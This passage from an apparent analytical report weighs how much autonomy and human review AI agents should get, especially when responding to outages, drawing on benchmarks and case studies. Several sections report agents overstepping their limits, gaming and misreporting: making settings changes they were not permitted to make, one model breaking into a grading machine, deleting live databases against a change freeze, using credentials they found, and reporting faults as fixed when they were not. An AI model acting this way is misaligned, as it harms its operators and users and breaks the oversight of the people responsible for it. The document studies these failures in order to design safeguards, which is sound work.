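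|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 10% of the time | 5 + 3*p* | 0.14 to 0.38 | 2.4 |
| 20% of the time | 6 + 6*p* | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 25% of the time | 6.5 + 7.5*p* | None | 0 |

Asking always helps most at 0.2, where a script and an agent both have an expected loss of 8. Even a perfect reviewer isn't worth asking if a review adds a loss of more than 8. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives an equivalent limit of 0.5 for a program whose mistakes all have a loss of 1. Declining is never worthwhile above that limit, which is the average loss from a random guess.

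A reviewer may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. With these costs, the band disappears when the share of agent tasks the reviewer misses and the share of script tasks the reviewer wrongly gives to an agent add up to 50%. Overall accuracy can hide these error rates. If a tenth of tasks need an agent, a reviewer who always approves a script is right 90% of the time but misses every task that needs an agent, so the review adds cost without any benefit.

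Under this rule, weaker reviewers should see fewer cases. An organisation that sets a reliability target instead of weighing how bad each mistake would be may send them more. When *READY or Not* (2026) lowered the assumed success rate of reviewers from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases going to review rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. Less reliable reviewers lower overall reliability, so the agent may keep only the cases where its confidence is highest. Of 496 policies, 311 sent every case to a person, and none of the others reached a reliability above 0.775.

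Waiting for a review takes time, and during an outage every minute of waiting adds to the loss unless the agent can do something useful in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models four tasks that share one human. Giving each task one unit of work the agent could do independently raised the best number of human answers in 59% of the simulated sets of tasks, and a second unit raised it again in 91%. An agent that can keep reading logs while it waits should therefore often ask more questions than one that has to stop.

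The band also depends on the recommender's estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. But no cut-off near the old one will catch a confident mistake. If a task has a true probability of 0.5 and the recommender says 0.05, the task gets a script and nobody reviews the choice. The average loss is 20, compared with 4 with a perfect reviewer. If the true probability is 0.05 and the recommender says 0.65, the task gets an unneeded agent, and the average loss is 9.5 instead of 2. The underestimate loses about twice as much, although the overestimate is further from the true probability.

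### Four points of review

A person can review the recommendation, the agent's plan, each action or the finished result. These checks catch different mistakes.

| What the person reviews | Too little autonomy | Too much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Can catch it, if the description shows that the task will change | Can catch it before the agent has any permissions |
| Plan | Can catch it, if the steps leave no room for surprises | Can catch needless steps and permissions |
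| Each action | Cannot catch it | Can stop a harmful action just before it happens |
| Result | Can catch it, if the reviewer looks for what is missing | Can catch it, but only after any damage |

Reviewing proposed actions can't reveal that a task needed more autonomy, because the mistake is a missing step that nobody proposed. In the Cloudflare outage, a reviewer would have had no reason to reject the script's harmless connection test at 11:35, and would not have been asked about the search that should have followed it. Requiring approval can even leave an agent with too little autonomy. If it has to wait for permission every time it reads a log, it has little more freedom than an assistant.

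*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed both kinds of check. It was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person approving actions could have refused the name change but would have had no reason to object to the waiting, which left the job undone.

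The same team studied 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects were visible. In 56 runs it lay in a plan or policy, so restoring an earlier state would only have repeated it. This supports checking plans and early steps. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it. A reviewer reading the record halfway through could have had the evidence needed to catch the error. However, a language model made these judgements, and the study included no successful runs, so it can't show how often a reviewer would have raised a false alarm.

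Plan review has a weakness on dynamic tasks. An engineer can approve a sensible plan for investigating an outage, but the plan can't include steps that depend on what the first checks find. The engineer would need to review the plan again when those findings change it.

Developers already combine several of these checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that code was correct. Relying on tests this way is convenient when an agent has produced a lot of code, but the review then misses any error the tests miss.

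A reviewer can also do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask a person for confirmation or hand over control, which lets the person change the details of an action or add missing information. Handing over control gives the reviewer some chance of correcting a plan that is too narrow, while rejecting the plan would only stop it.

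### What people catch when they approve actions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how well people review the actions of its coding agent and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It wanted to compare human approval with an automated check, in which a model examines proposed actions and blocks those it judges too risky. In the study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

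The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check didn't get worse. Fatigue or habit is a natural explanation for the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and some of the decline could reflect who ended up with long sessions.

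Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have helped little. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so people and the check tended to miss the same commands. Radpour's figures for a second checker assumed that the two checkers' misses were independent, which would have overstated the benefit here.

A rough calculation shows what this means for the price of approval. Suppose answering a prompt takes $1 of somebody's time and a dangerous action does $5,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions is worth asking if at least one action in 680 is dangerous. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the figure is one in 250. If the automated check is already running, the reviewer adds only six catches per 1,053 dangerous commands, so asking is worthwhile only if about one action in 28 is dangerous.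 (This ignores the cost of refusing safe actions, which would make asking less worthwhile still.)

Anthropic's records of ordinary use show that users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. The 39% suggests that people read plans before deciding, but it doesn't prove that they are good at finding faults, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else. The testers were never given a dangerous plan, so the study doesn't show how many they would have caught.

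The 13.6% may not generalise. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that users could do without prompts. The testers were not risking their own work and had not been told that their handling of prompts was being measured. An engineer responsible for a live database might read prompts more carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on).

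Its results from real use agree with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

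The automated check also does worse on some real mistakes than on the staged ones. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reviews every action carefully.

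People do much better when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands under time pressure. Players caught about two thirds of the threats on average, but about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the point of the game was to spot them. The game and Anthropic's study used different people and commands, so the gap between 66% and 13.6% doesn't cleanly measure how much expecting danger helps. The gap is still a reason to keep routine prompts away from reviewers, so that a request for approval signals that something may be wrong.

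Experienced users seem to move in this direction on their own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. The Singapore Consensus adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Supervising the agent while it works can show them that it has stalled or gone off course, which they can't learn from approving individual actions.

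### Results that look right

A script that reports "all well" during an outage gives a reviewer no reason to object. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people deal with a similar problem in code. They asked 36 people to each do six short programming tasks using a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the provided checks but contained a defect. The instructions warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

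Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they need a second opinion.

In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did some checking beyond the required test. But in 23 of them the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not have. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the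 defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so telling reviewers to take longer might not help much. Telling them what the passing checks had left untested would probably be more useful.

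A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task whose code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% wouldn't apply to other work.

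Rates like these would greatly affect the review band. Suppose a reviewer of recommendations missed 60% of the tasks that needed an agent but never proposed one needlessly. With the costs used above, that reviewer wouldn't be worth asking at any probability.

### Reviewers who tire or lose their skills

Asking a human to review more actions can make each review less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automated guard scored the risk of each action and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect up to a fixed number of reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%.

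With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer. It let 42% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything. Leaving out the least risky actions helped because they would have taken the reviewer's attention away from the dangerous ones.

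Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so 64% and 72% aren't targets for a real team. The result also depends on a guard that can identify at least some of the harmless actions. If it can't, sending fewer actions to the reviewer will let more dangerous ones through.

When agents act faster than people can review, reviewers may start approving by reflex long before any accident reveals the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". An organisation that checks only whether somebody approved each action won't notice, because its records will look the same as before.

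*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automation does more than tire people. They also get less practice at the work itself, so over time they become worse at judging it and at taking over when the automation fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. The paper connects it with more recent research on lost skills and on people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

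Their argument applies to both mistakes. A reviewer who has lost the skill to judge an agent's work will miss more of its harmful actions. The same person will also need longer to take over from a stuck script, which makes too little autonomy more harmful. Assigning a human as the fallback therefore limits the harm from either mistake only if that person still does some of the work.

The paper recommends that developers build in deliberate pauses and help reviewers regain an overview of what the agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and help them keep up their skills in the job itself. These remedies come from earlier research on people and machines, and the paper doesn't test them on agents. It also notes that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. A recommender could easily avoid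 this by asking the reviewer how much a task is likely to change before showing its own estimate.

### How much to review

The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published in October 2026, includes a simple model of how many of an agent's actions people should review. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c*ᵣ the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action before errors spread. The average cost per action is

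*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*).

The number β describes how strongly errors spread. If nobody checks an action, its mistake can carry over into later actions that nobody checks either, so harm rises faster than *a*. The cost is lowest where reviewing slightly fewer actions would save exactly as much as it adds in harm:

−*c*ᵣ + *h* + 2β*ha* = 0,

which gives

*a*\* = (*c*ᵣ − *h*) / (2β*h*).

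The share of actions to leave unreviewed is *a*\*, so the share to review is 1 − *a*\*. The formula applies only if errors spread (β > 0) and the harm from one action is below the cost of a review (*h* < *c*ᵣ). If *h* is at least *c*ᵣ, people should review every action. If *h* is lower and errors don't spread, they should review none.

With β = 1.5 and the harm *h* at 80% of the cost of a review, *a*\* is 0.08, so people should review 92% of actions. If *h* is 30% of the review cost, *a*\* is 0.78 and they should review 22%. (The book describes the harm in this second case as "a third" of the review cost, but an exact third gives an *a*\* of 0.67.) If *h* is below a quarter of the review cost, the formula gives an *a*\* above 1, which means no review is worthwhile.

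The model assumes that a review catches every harmful action, which none of the experiments supports. Suppose instead that it catches a share *k*, and that the harm it misses doesn't spread. The best share to leave unreviewed becomes

*a*\* = (*c*ᵣ − *kh*) / (2β*h*).

If *h* stays at 80% of the review cost and *k* is 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the share to review falls from 92% to 63%. As in the review band, poor reviewers should see fewer cases. The harm per action hasn't changed, though, so the organisation needs some other protection against it.

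According to the book, the formula is a conceptual model whose parameters nobody has estimated. The formula treats every action as equally risky and every review as equally burdensome, so it can't show which actions to review and leaves out reviewer fatigue. It counts only the harm that actions do, so a script that never takes a harmful step would need no review, even if it left an outage unresolved.

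### Spending limited reviewer time

An organisation with a fixed amount of reviewer time has to choose which cases to review first. Franc and colleagues prove that, when a program must decide a minimum share of cases by itself, it should keep those with the lowest expected loss and send the rest to reviewers. This works if reviewers handle every case equally well and equally quickly. Otherwise, expected loss isn't enough to choose which cases to review, because a person may be unable to improve a very risky decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where a model is uncertain from cases where human input would improve the decision.

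A practical rule is to rank possible reviews by how much each is likely to save per minute. Multiply the chance of a mistake by the loss it would cause and by the chance that the reviewer will catch it, subtract the expected loss from any mistakes the reviewer might introduce, and divide by the minutes needed. The numbers here are invented, and for simplicity the reviewer introduces no new mistakes:

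| Possible review | Minutes | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Chance of catching it | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script's all-clear on a live service | 15 | 5% | $20,000 | 40% | $27 |
| An agent's plan for moving a database | 20 | 10% | $5,000 | 60% | $15 |
| The choice between an assistant and an agent for a meeting summary | 10 | 50% | $40 | 80% | $1.60 |
| 60 routine action prompts | 30 | 0.1% each | $5,000 | 14% | $1.40 |

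The meeting summary is the most uncertain case, but neither choice can do much harm. The script's all-clear comes first for human review, even though the script is probably right and can't damage anything itself, because an unnoticed outage would do so much harm. A queue made up only of agents' requests for approval would leave out the all-clear.

A reviewer with an hour should do the two most valuable checks first, while still fresh, which takes 35 minutes. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, the other two checks are barely worth doing. An automated check can screen the routine prompts, leaving the reviewer 25 minutes for a plan that changes or an agent that stops to ask for help.

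## Worked case: responding to outages and attacks

One level of autonomy rarely suits a whole outage. STRIDE's high dynamism score for a Kubernetes incident covers only the search for the cause. Somebody also has to notice the fault, limit the harm, repair the fault and prevent a recurrence. These stages differ in how much they change while people work on them and in how much damage a wrong step can do.

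### Five stages of an incident

*Detection* means noticing that something is wrong and working out which alerts belong together. *Diagnosis* finds the cause. *Containment* limits the harm before anyone has removed the cause, for example by sending traffic to healthy machines. *Repair* removes the cause. *Follow-up* confirms that the repair lasts, cleans up leftover damage and records what happened.

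| Stage | How dynamic it is | What delay costs | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Low for familiar signs, medium when faults overlap | Every later stage starts later | Nothing has changed yet, though a false alarm wastes attention |
| Diagnosis | High, since each finding affects the next check | The service usually stays down | Reading changes nothing |
| Containment | Low to medium, since there are only a few measures to choose from | Harm spreads to more users or machines | Usually everything, since traffic can go back where it was |
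| Repair | Medium to high, since one change may reveal a second fault | The service stays down or impaired | Settings and software versions, but deleted data only if a backup survives |
| Follow-up | Medium | Little per hour, unless the fault returns | Most things, except erased logs |

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed several thousand past incidents in Meta's systems for ranking and recommending content, and found that the typical time needed to end the harm varied more than tenfold. Engineers ended some incidents by reversing a change or moving traffic elsewhere, while others required them to repair data or retrain a model.

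### Detection and diagnosis

Fixed rules can do much of the detection. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran three demonstration web applications and introduced about sixty faults into each over an hour, with about six active at a time. Every two minutes, the system under test received all the alerts so far and had 110 seconds to group them into incidents, locate the causes and make repairs. Each step earned a third of the credit for a fault, but only if the earlier steps had succeeded.

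Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules, then makes a single model call per round to plan the diagnosis and repair. A runbook with no model scored 33.5, better than 17 of the 18 combinations of an AI method and a model. Two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

On this test, more autonomy mostly gave worse results. But the same team wrote the runbook and assembled the faults, so the runbook may have suited those faults unusually well. The AI methods also used cheap models (Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) and worked for under two minutes at a time, which suits a fixed procedure better than an open-ended search.

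Agents can also have trouble recognising that nothing is wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four agents about a healthy application and a faulty one. All four took longer on the healthy one, with Claude Code averaging 348 seconds compared with 92 on the faulty one. Some agents reported incidents that didn't exist. The study has only 72 runs, and the team sells a product that gives agents a map of likely causes, so it had an interest in showing that agents do badly without one. The results are still a reason to use ordinary alerts, rather than an agent, to determine whether there is an incident.

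Those alerts can be more sensitive when they start an agent than when they call a person, because a needless start uses some computing but wakes nobody. Meta starts its investigating agent, Diviner, on signs too weak to open an incident for an engineer, and the findings then typically arrive about half an hour sooner.

The case for an agent is much stronger in diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues describe a recurring symptom at Meta, a sudden rise in rejected requests. The cause could be a failing upstream service, test traffic, a software change or incompatible requests. Each required different evidence, so no single order of checks would suit every case.

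Diviner chooses its own checks but can't change the systems it inspects, so engineers still make every repair. It found the exact cause in 45% of the cases the team could score, and at least a useful direction in 60%. In about 100 recent incidents with detailed timings, it typically took seven minutes to find its first useful lead.

Freedom to investigate was only part of what made Diviner useful. The team ran the same Claude model with and without the rest of the system, which includes diagnostic procedures written by the engineers who run each service, records of past incidents and rules about evidence. With these additions, the model scored 11 percentage points higher on finding the exact cause and took about half as long. One rule says a query that times out doesn't count as proof that nothing is wrong. Another limits how many queries can run at once, because even an agent that can only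 read data can query fast enough to overload the monitoring tools engineers need during an outage.

### From the right cause to the wrong repair

A correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a correct repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with R2Act, a benchmark of 302 faults in a demonstration online shop. Each AI system had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then propose a repair. The strongest models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid. For example, a model might restart a service that couldn't look up other services' addresses, when the lookup itself needed repair.

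Qi and colleagues also tested a simple table that assigns one repair to each type of fault, giving it the correct diagnosis each time. The table's repairs were valid in 59.9% of cases, compared with 60.5% for the best model on the cases it had diagnosed correctly. Letting a model choose the repair was therefore barely better than looking it up. Some working repairs may have been marked invalid, since a repair had to match one that the team had listed. When the team tested one model's repairs on the live shop, all 146 of the 302 that had been marked valid succeeded. This doesn't show how many of the repairs marked invalid would also have worked.

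People do far better than AI systems at repairing databases, at least on the tasks in *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The best automated system safely repaired 17.9% of 106 faults in running databases, compared with 93.4% for human administrators. Of the 848 automated runs, 19.6% achieved the required recovery but only 12.4% did so safely, so more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint.

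In SRE-Marathon, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. This reflects speed more than ability, because the test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and an engineer who needed 45 minutes would have repaired none. Tian and colleagues compare two runs with the same kind of fault, a faulty software version that needed to be rolled back. Keep-agent rolled it back within three minutes. Claude Code found the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety controls blocked. It restored the old version too late for the repair to take effect.

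Acting can also leave users worse off than doing nothing. With Kimi K2.5, one of the methods in SRE-Marathon increased slow or failed traffic by about 50% compared with a run without intervention, and the runbook increased it by 11%. Small differences mean little, since a method that apparently changed nothing still did 7% better than no intervention.

Newer models do better, though repairs remain hard. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 454 database faults. The best agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, and most agents scored below 45. The score combines how well the database ran afterwards with a language model's grade for the agent's written report, so it isn't the share of databases repaired and can't be compared directly with the 17.9% in DBA-Bench.

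### Agents that fix the fault and still fail

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) look more closely at where repairs go wrong. They built 20 tasks on realistic business applications, including a chat service, an online shop and a company management system, and planted one or more faults in each. An agent had an hour and limited permissions. When it declared the work finished, the test sent the service more traffic for three minutes, restarted it or triggered the fault again. The test also checked that the agent had changed only what the task permitted.

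Ten models made 3,000 runs at various reasoning efforts, and about 38% passed. Fu and colleagues give the pass rate of their best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort, as 64.3% in their summary but as 65% and 60% elsewhere. Averaged across effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, compared with 37% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 36% for the older Claude Opus 5. Raising reasoning effort helped much less than using a newer model. For the eight models with five comparable settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest effort to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

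Agents typically took their first correct step after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they carried out every step of the reference repair, but 672 of these runs still failed. In 340 of the 672, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered when the test measured it. A backlog of messages might still be draining, for instance, or the fault might have left duplicate records that nobody had cleared.

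Another 329 failed a safety check, often because of a change that the repair didn't need. In 145 runs the agent moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it set a limit on database connections correctly but then raised it too far. Agents that left the system alone after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap, since agents tend to make more changes on them. But on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct step did better than those that waited five minutes or more.

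Some agents stopped too early and others did too much. An organisation could avoid both mistakes by withdrawing an agent's permission to make changes once the repair is in place, and using a separate check to decide when the incident is over.

That check has to run for long enough. In a variation on one task, Fu and colleagues had an outside process bring the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after a test succeeded before the fault returned. The fixed script in the Cloudflare example would have made the same mistake at 11:35. Being free to choose the next step doesn't help an agent that thinks the problem is already solved.

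### Changes nobody asked for

In 448 of the 3,000 runs, or about 15%, the agent made a settings change that the task did not permit. Fu and colleagues have details for 439 of these. In 261, the agent altered a different part of the system from the one with the fault. In 51, it altered protected database settings, and in 57 it changed the right setting, but by too much. Not every unpermitted change would do damage in practice.

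Unpermitted changes account for 29% of Claude Opus 5's failures, 20% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 9% of GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6 Astra, that is roughly 4% of all runs, excluding those that ran out of time.

An impossible task can lead to more serious behaviour. In an early version of the test, Fu and colleagues left out information that the agent needed to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 responded by breaking into the grading machine and running its own code there.

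Vague requests also cause trouble, and people often write them during an outage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured the effect of such requests with UnderSpecBench. They wrote 32 versions of the request for each of 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a test server, for 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target and how far any harm could spread. The agents ran without human approval.

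When an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. As a share of all runs, including those in which it held back, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. Naming the target mattered most. When the request named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest.

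How far harm could spread made little difference to whether the agents acted. They acted on 65.5% of requests that affected a contained system and 64.0% of those that affected a shared or live one. They overreached most in the kinds of work closest to incident response, with rates of 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. The models were small or are now old, and most of the prompts were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often a current agent would overreach. They suggest that an organisation can't rely on an agent to demand more certainty before a more dangerous action, so it has to enforce that rule outside the model.

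Real accidents show how bad the damage can be. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe three:

- In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, although the founder had declared a freeze on changes. The agent said that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Replit's own rollback feature restored the data.
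- In February 2026, an agent moving infrastructure for the course provider DataTalks.Club worked from an out-of-date record of the system. It deleted the live database together with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy they held internally.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS was working on a test system when its login details failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from backups of its own, and later added a delay to deletions.

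Ji and colleagues add that the PocketOS deletion disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the company's system. None of the three agents was responding to an outage, so the accidents are evidence about excess authority in general. We also can't tell from them how often such accidents happen, because nobody reports the thousands of uneventful runs. In all three accidents, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because somebody had a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

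Kaya and colleagues tested both kinds of protection. They first used a script to make a set of typical mistakes on four common databases. The minimum backup that each vendor recommends restored every tracked record that was lost. They then let six small models work on nine kinds of database without those backups. In 215 of the 392 runs that lost protected data, the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original. A backup is therefore of little use if the agent can delete it too.

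Restricting an agent's permissions gave only limited protection. The restricted accounts generally couldn't delete whole tables, but on most databases they could still delete individual records, since ordinary applications need to. The team had also left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 runs, mostly after the database had refused a request, but one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 runs in which it saw the password. In practice, an agent's permissions included those of any credentials it could find, much as at PocketOS.

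### What a faster response is worth

A slow response also causes harm, which has to be weighed against these risks. Among Meta teams that had written procedures for Diviner, the time from detection to the end of the harm was about 52% shorter in incidents where engineers used it. Among teams without such procedures, it was only 0% to 10% shorter. Ghosh and colleagues compared incidents after the fact instead of assigning Diviner at random, so differences in staffing or in the kinds of incident may explain some of the gap. Diviner doesn't make repairs, so any time it saved came from investigation.

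An illustrative calculation shows how much damage a faster response could justify. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and a person needs 45 minutes to end it. An agent ends it in 10 minutes with probability 0.6. If the agent fails, the person starts after those 10 minutes. The expected length of the outage with the agent is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 + 45) = 28 minutes,

which costs $28,000 instead of $45,000. The agent is worth using if the damage it adds averages less than $17,000 per incident. If it does something harmful in 5% of incidents, each harmful act can cost up to $340,000 on average. If it does so in 15%, the limit is about $113,000.

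These figures are close to some of the results in Incident-Arena. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs and made unpermitted changes in roughly 4%, compared with 15% across all models. But many of those changes would cost far less than $113,000. A wrong setting that prolongs the outage by 20 minutes costs $20,000, well within either limit. If an agent deleted the database and took the service down for a day, the loss would be $1.44 million, and the agent would be worth using only if this happened in fewer than 1.2% of incidents.

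The agent's success rate matters just as much. With a success probability of *q*, the agent saves 45*q* − 10 minutes on average, so below 22% it prolongs the average outage even if it does no damage. The best system in DBA-Bench succeeded 17.9% of the time, which would make the average outage about two minutes longer. Having the person start at the same time as the agent removes this penalty, and at *q* = 0.6 it increases the saving from 17 minutes to 21. But two parties changing a live system at once can interfere with each other, so this works best if the agent only investigates.

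Suppose the agent may investigate freely but not repair anything. It finds the cause within 10 minutes with probability 0.6, and a person then takes 5 minutes to check the finding and make the repair. Otherwise the person again starts from scratch after 10 minutes. The expected length is

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 55 = 31 minutes,

which saves $14,000. Permission to make the repair adds only the remaining $3,000. The extra damage from that permission therefore has to average less than $3,000 per incident, which means less than $60,000 per harmful act at a 5% rate, or $20,000 at 15%. Comparing a fully autonomous agent with no agent at all hides this, because most of the $17,000 comes from the investigation.

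Restricting the agent could even shorten outages. In R2Act, models were much better at finding causes than at choosing repairs. If the agent found the cause 80% of the time but could repair it only 60% of the time, leaving the repair to a person would reduce the expected outage to 23 minutes, compared with 28 for the agent acting alone. At Diviner's 45% rate for exact causes, the expected outage would be 37 minutes, still 8 minutes shorter than with no agent. Confident wrong answers would reduce these savings, since the person might spend time pursuing them.

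These results depend on someone being ready to make the repair. If the only engineer is busy with another failure and needs 25 minutes instead of 5, letting the agent make the repair is worth $15,000 per incident, and the limits rise to $300,000 and $100,000 per harmful act. An organisation could reasonably give an agent more authority when nobody is available than when a team is already at work.

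### A level for each stage

The evidence supports different amounts of adaptivity and authority at each stage of an outage:

| Stage | Who chooses the next step | What the AI may do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fixed rules, with a model call to help group alerts | Start an investigation |
| Diagnosis | An agent | Read anything relevant, with a limit on queries |
| Containment | A script, with an agent to suggest where to apply it | Use a short list of reversible measures |
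| Repair | A script for known faults, an agent's proposal for others | Reverse recent changes on named systems |
| Follow-up | A script for repeated checks, an assistant for the written account | Nothing that affects the live system |

In diagnosis, too little autonomy is usually the worse mistake. The service stays down until the cause is found, the right path is hard to foresee, and an agent with read-only access has few ways to do lasting harm. This is the only stage where underestimating dynamism is clearly likely to do serious harm. SRE-Marathon is the main evidence against this view, so a team with a good runbook should follow the runbook first and bring in the agent as soon as that finds nothing.

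Containment calls for the opposite, little adaptivity but real authority. Waiting is harmful, the useful measures are few and familiar, and an engineer can reverse most of them in minutes. A script with permission to move traffic may do better than an agent that has to ask for approval. The script still needs an automatic test of whether users are better off afterwards, because interventions often made matters worse in SRE-Marathon.

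How much the AI should do alone depends on the repair. Restoring yesterday's settings is easy to reverse, so the AI can do it alone if somebody has named the system in advance as one it may restore. It should wait for a person's approval before deleting or changing data, even if the outage costs $1,000 a minute, unless there is a tested backup that the AI can't reach. People who approve a long series of actions miss most of the dangerous ones, so most of the protection has to come from limits on what the AI can do.

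Too much autonomy is the worse mistake in follow-up, because an hour's delay does little harm and the service has only just recovered. An agent also shouldn't be the only source for what happened. Kaya and colleagues' agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the runs in which they caused it, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing one.

### When somebody is attacking

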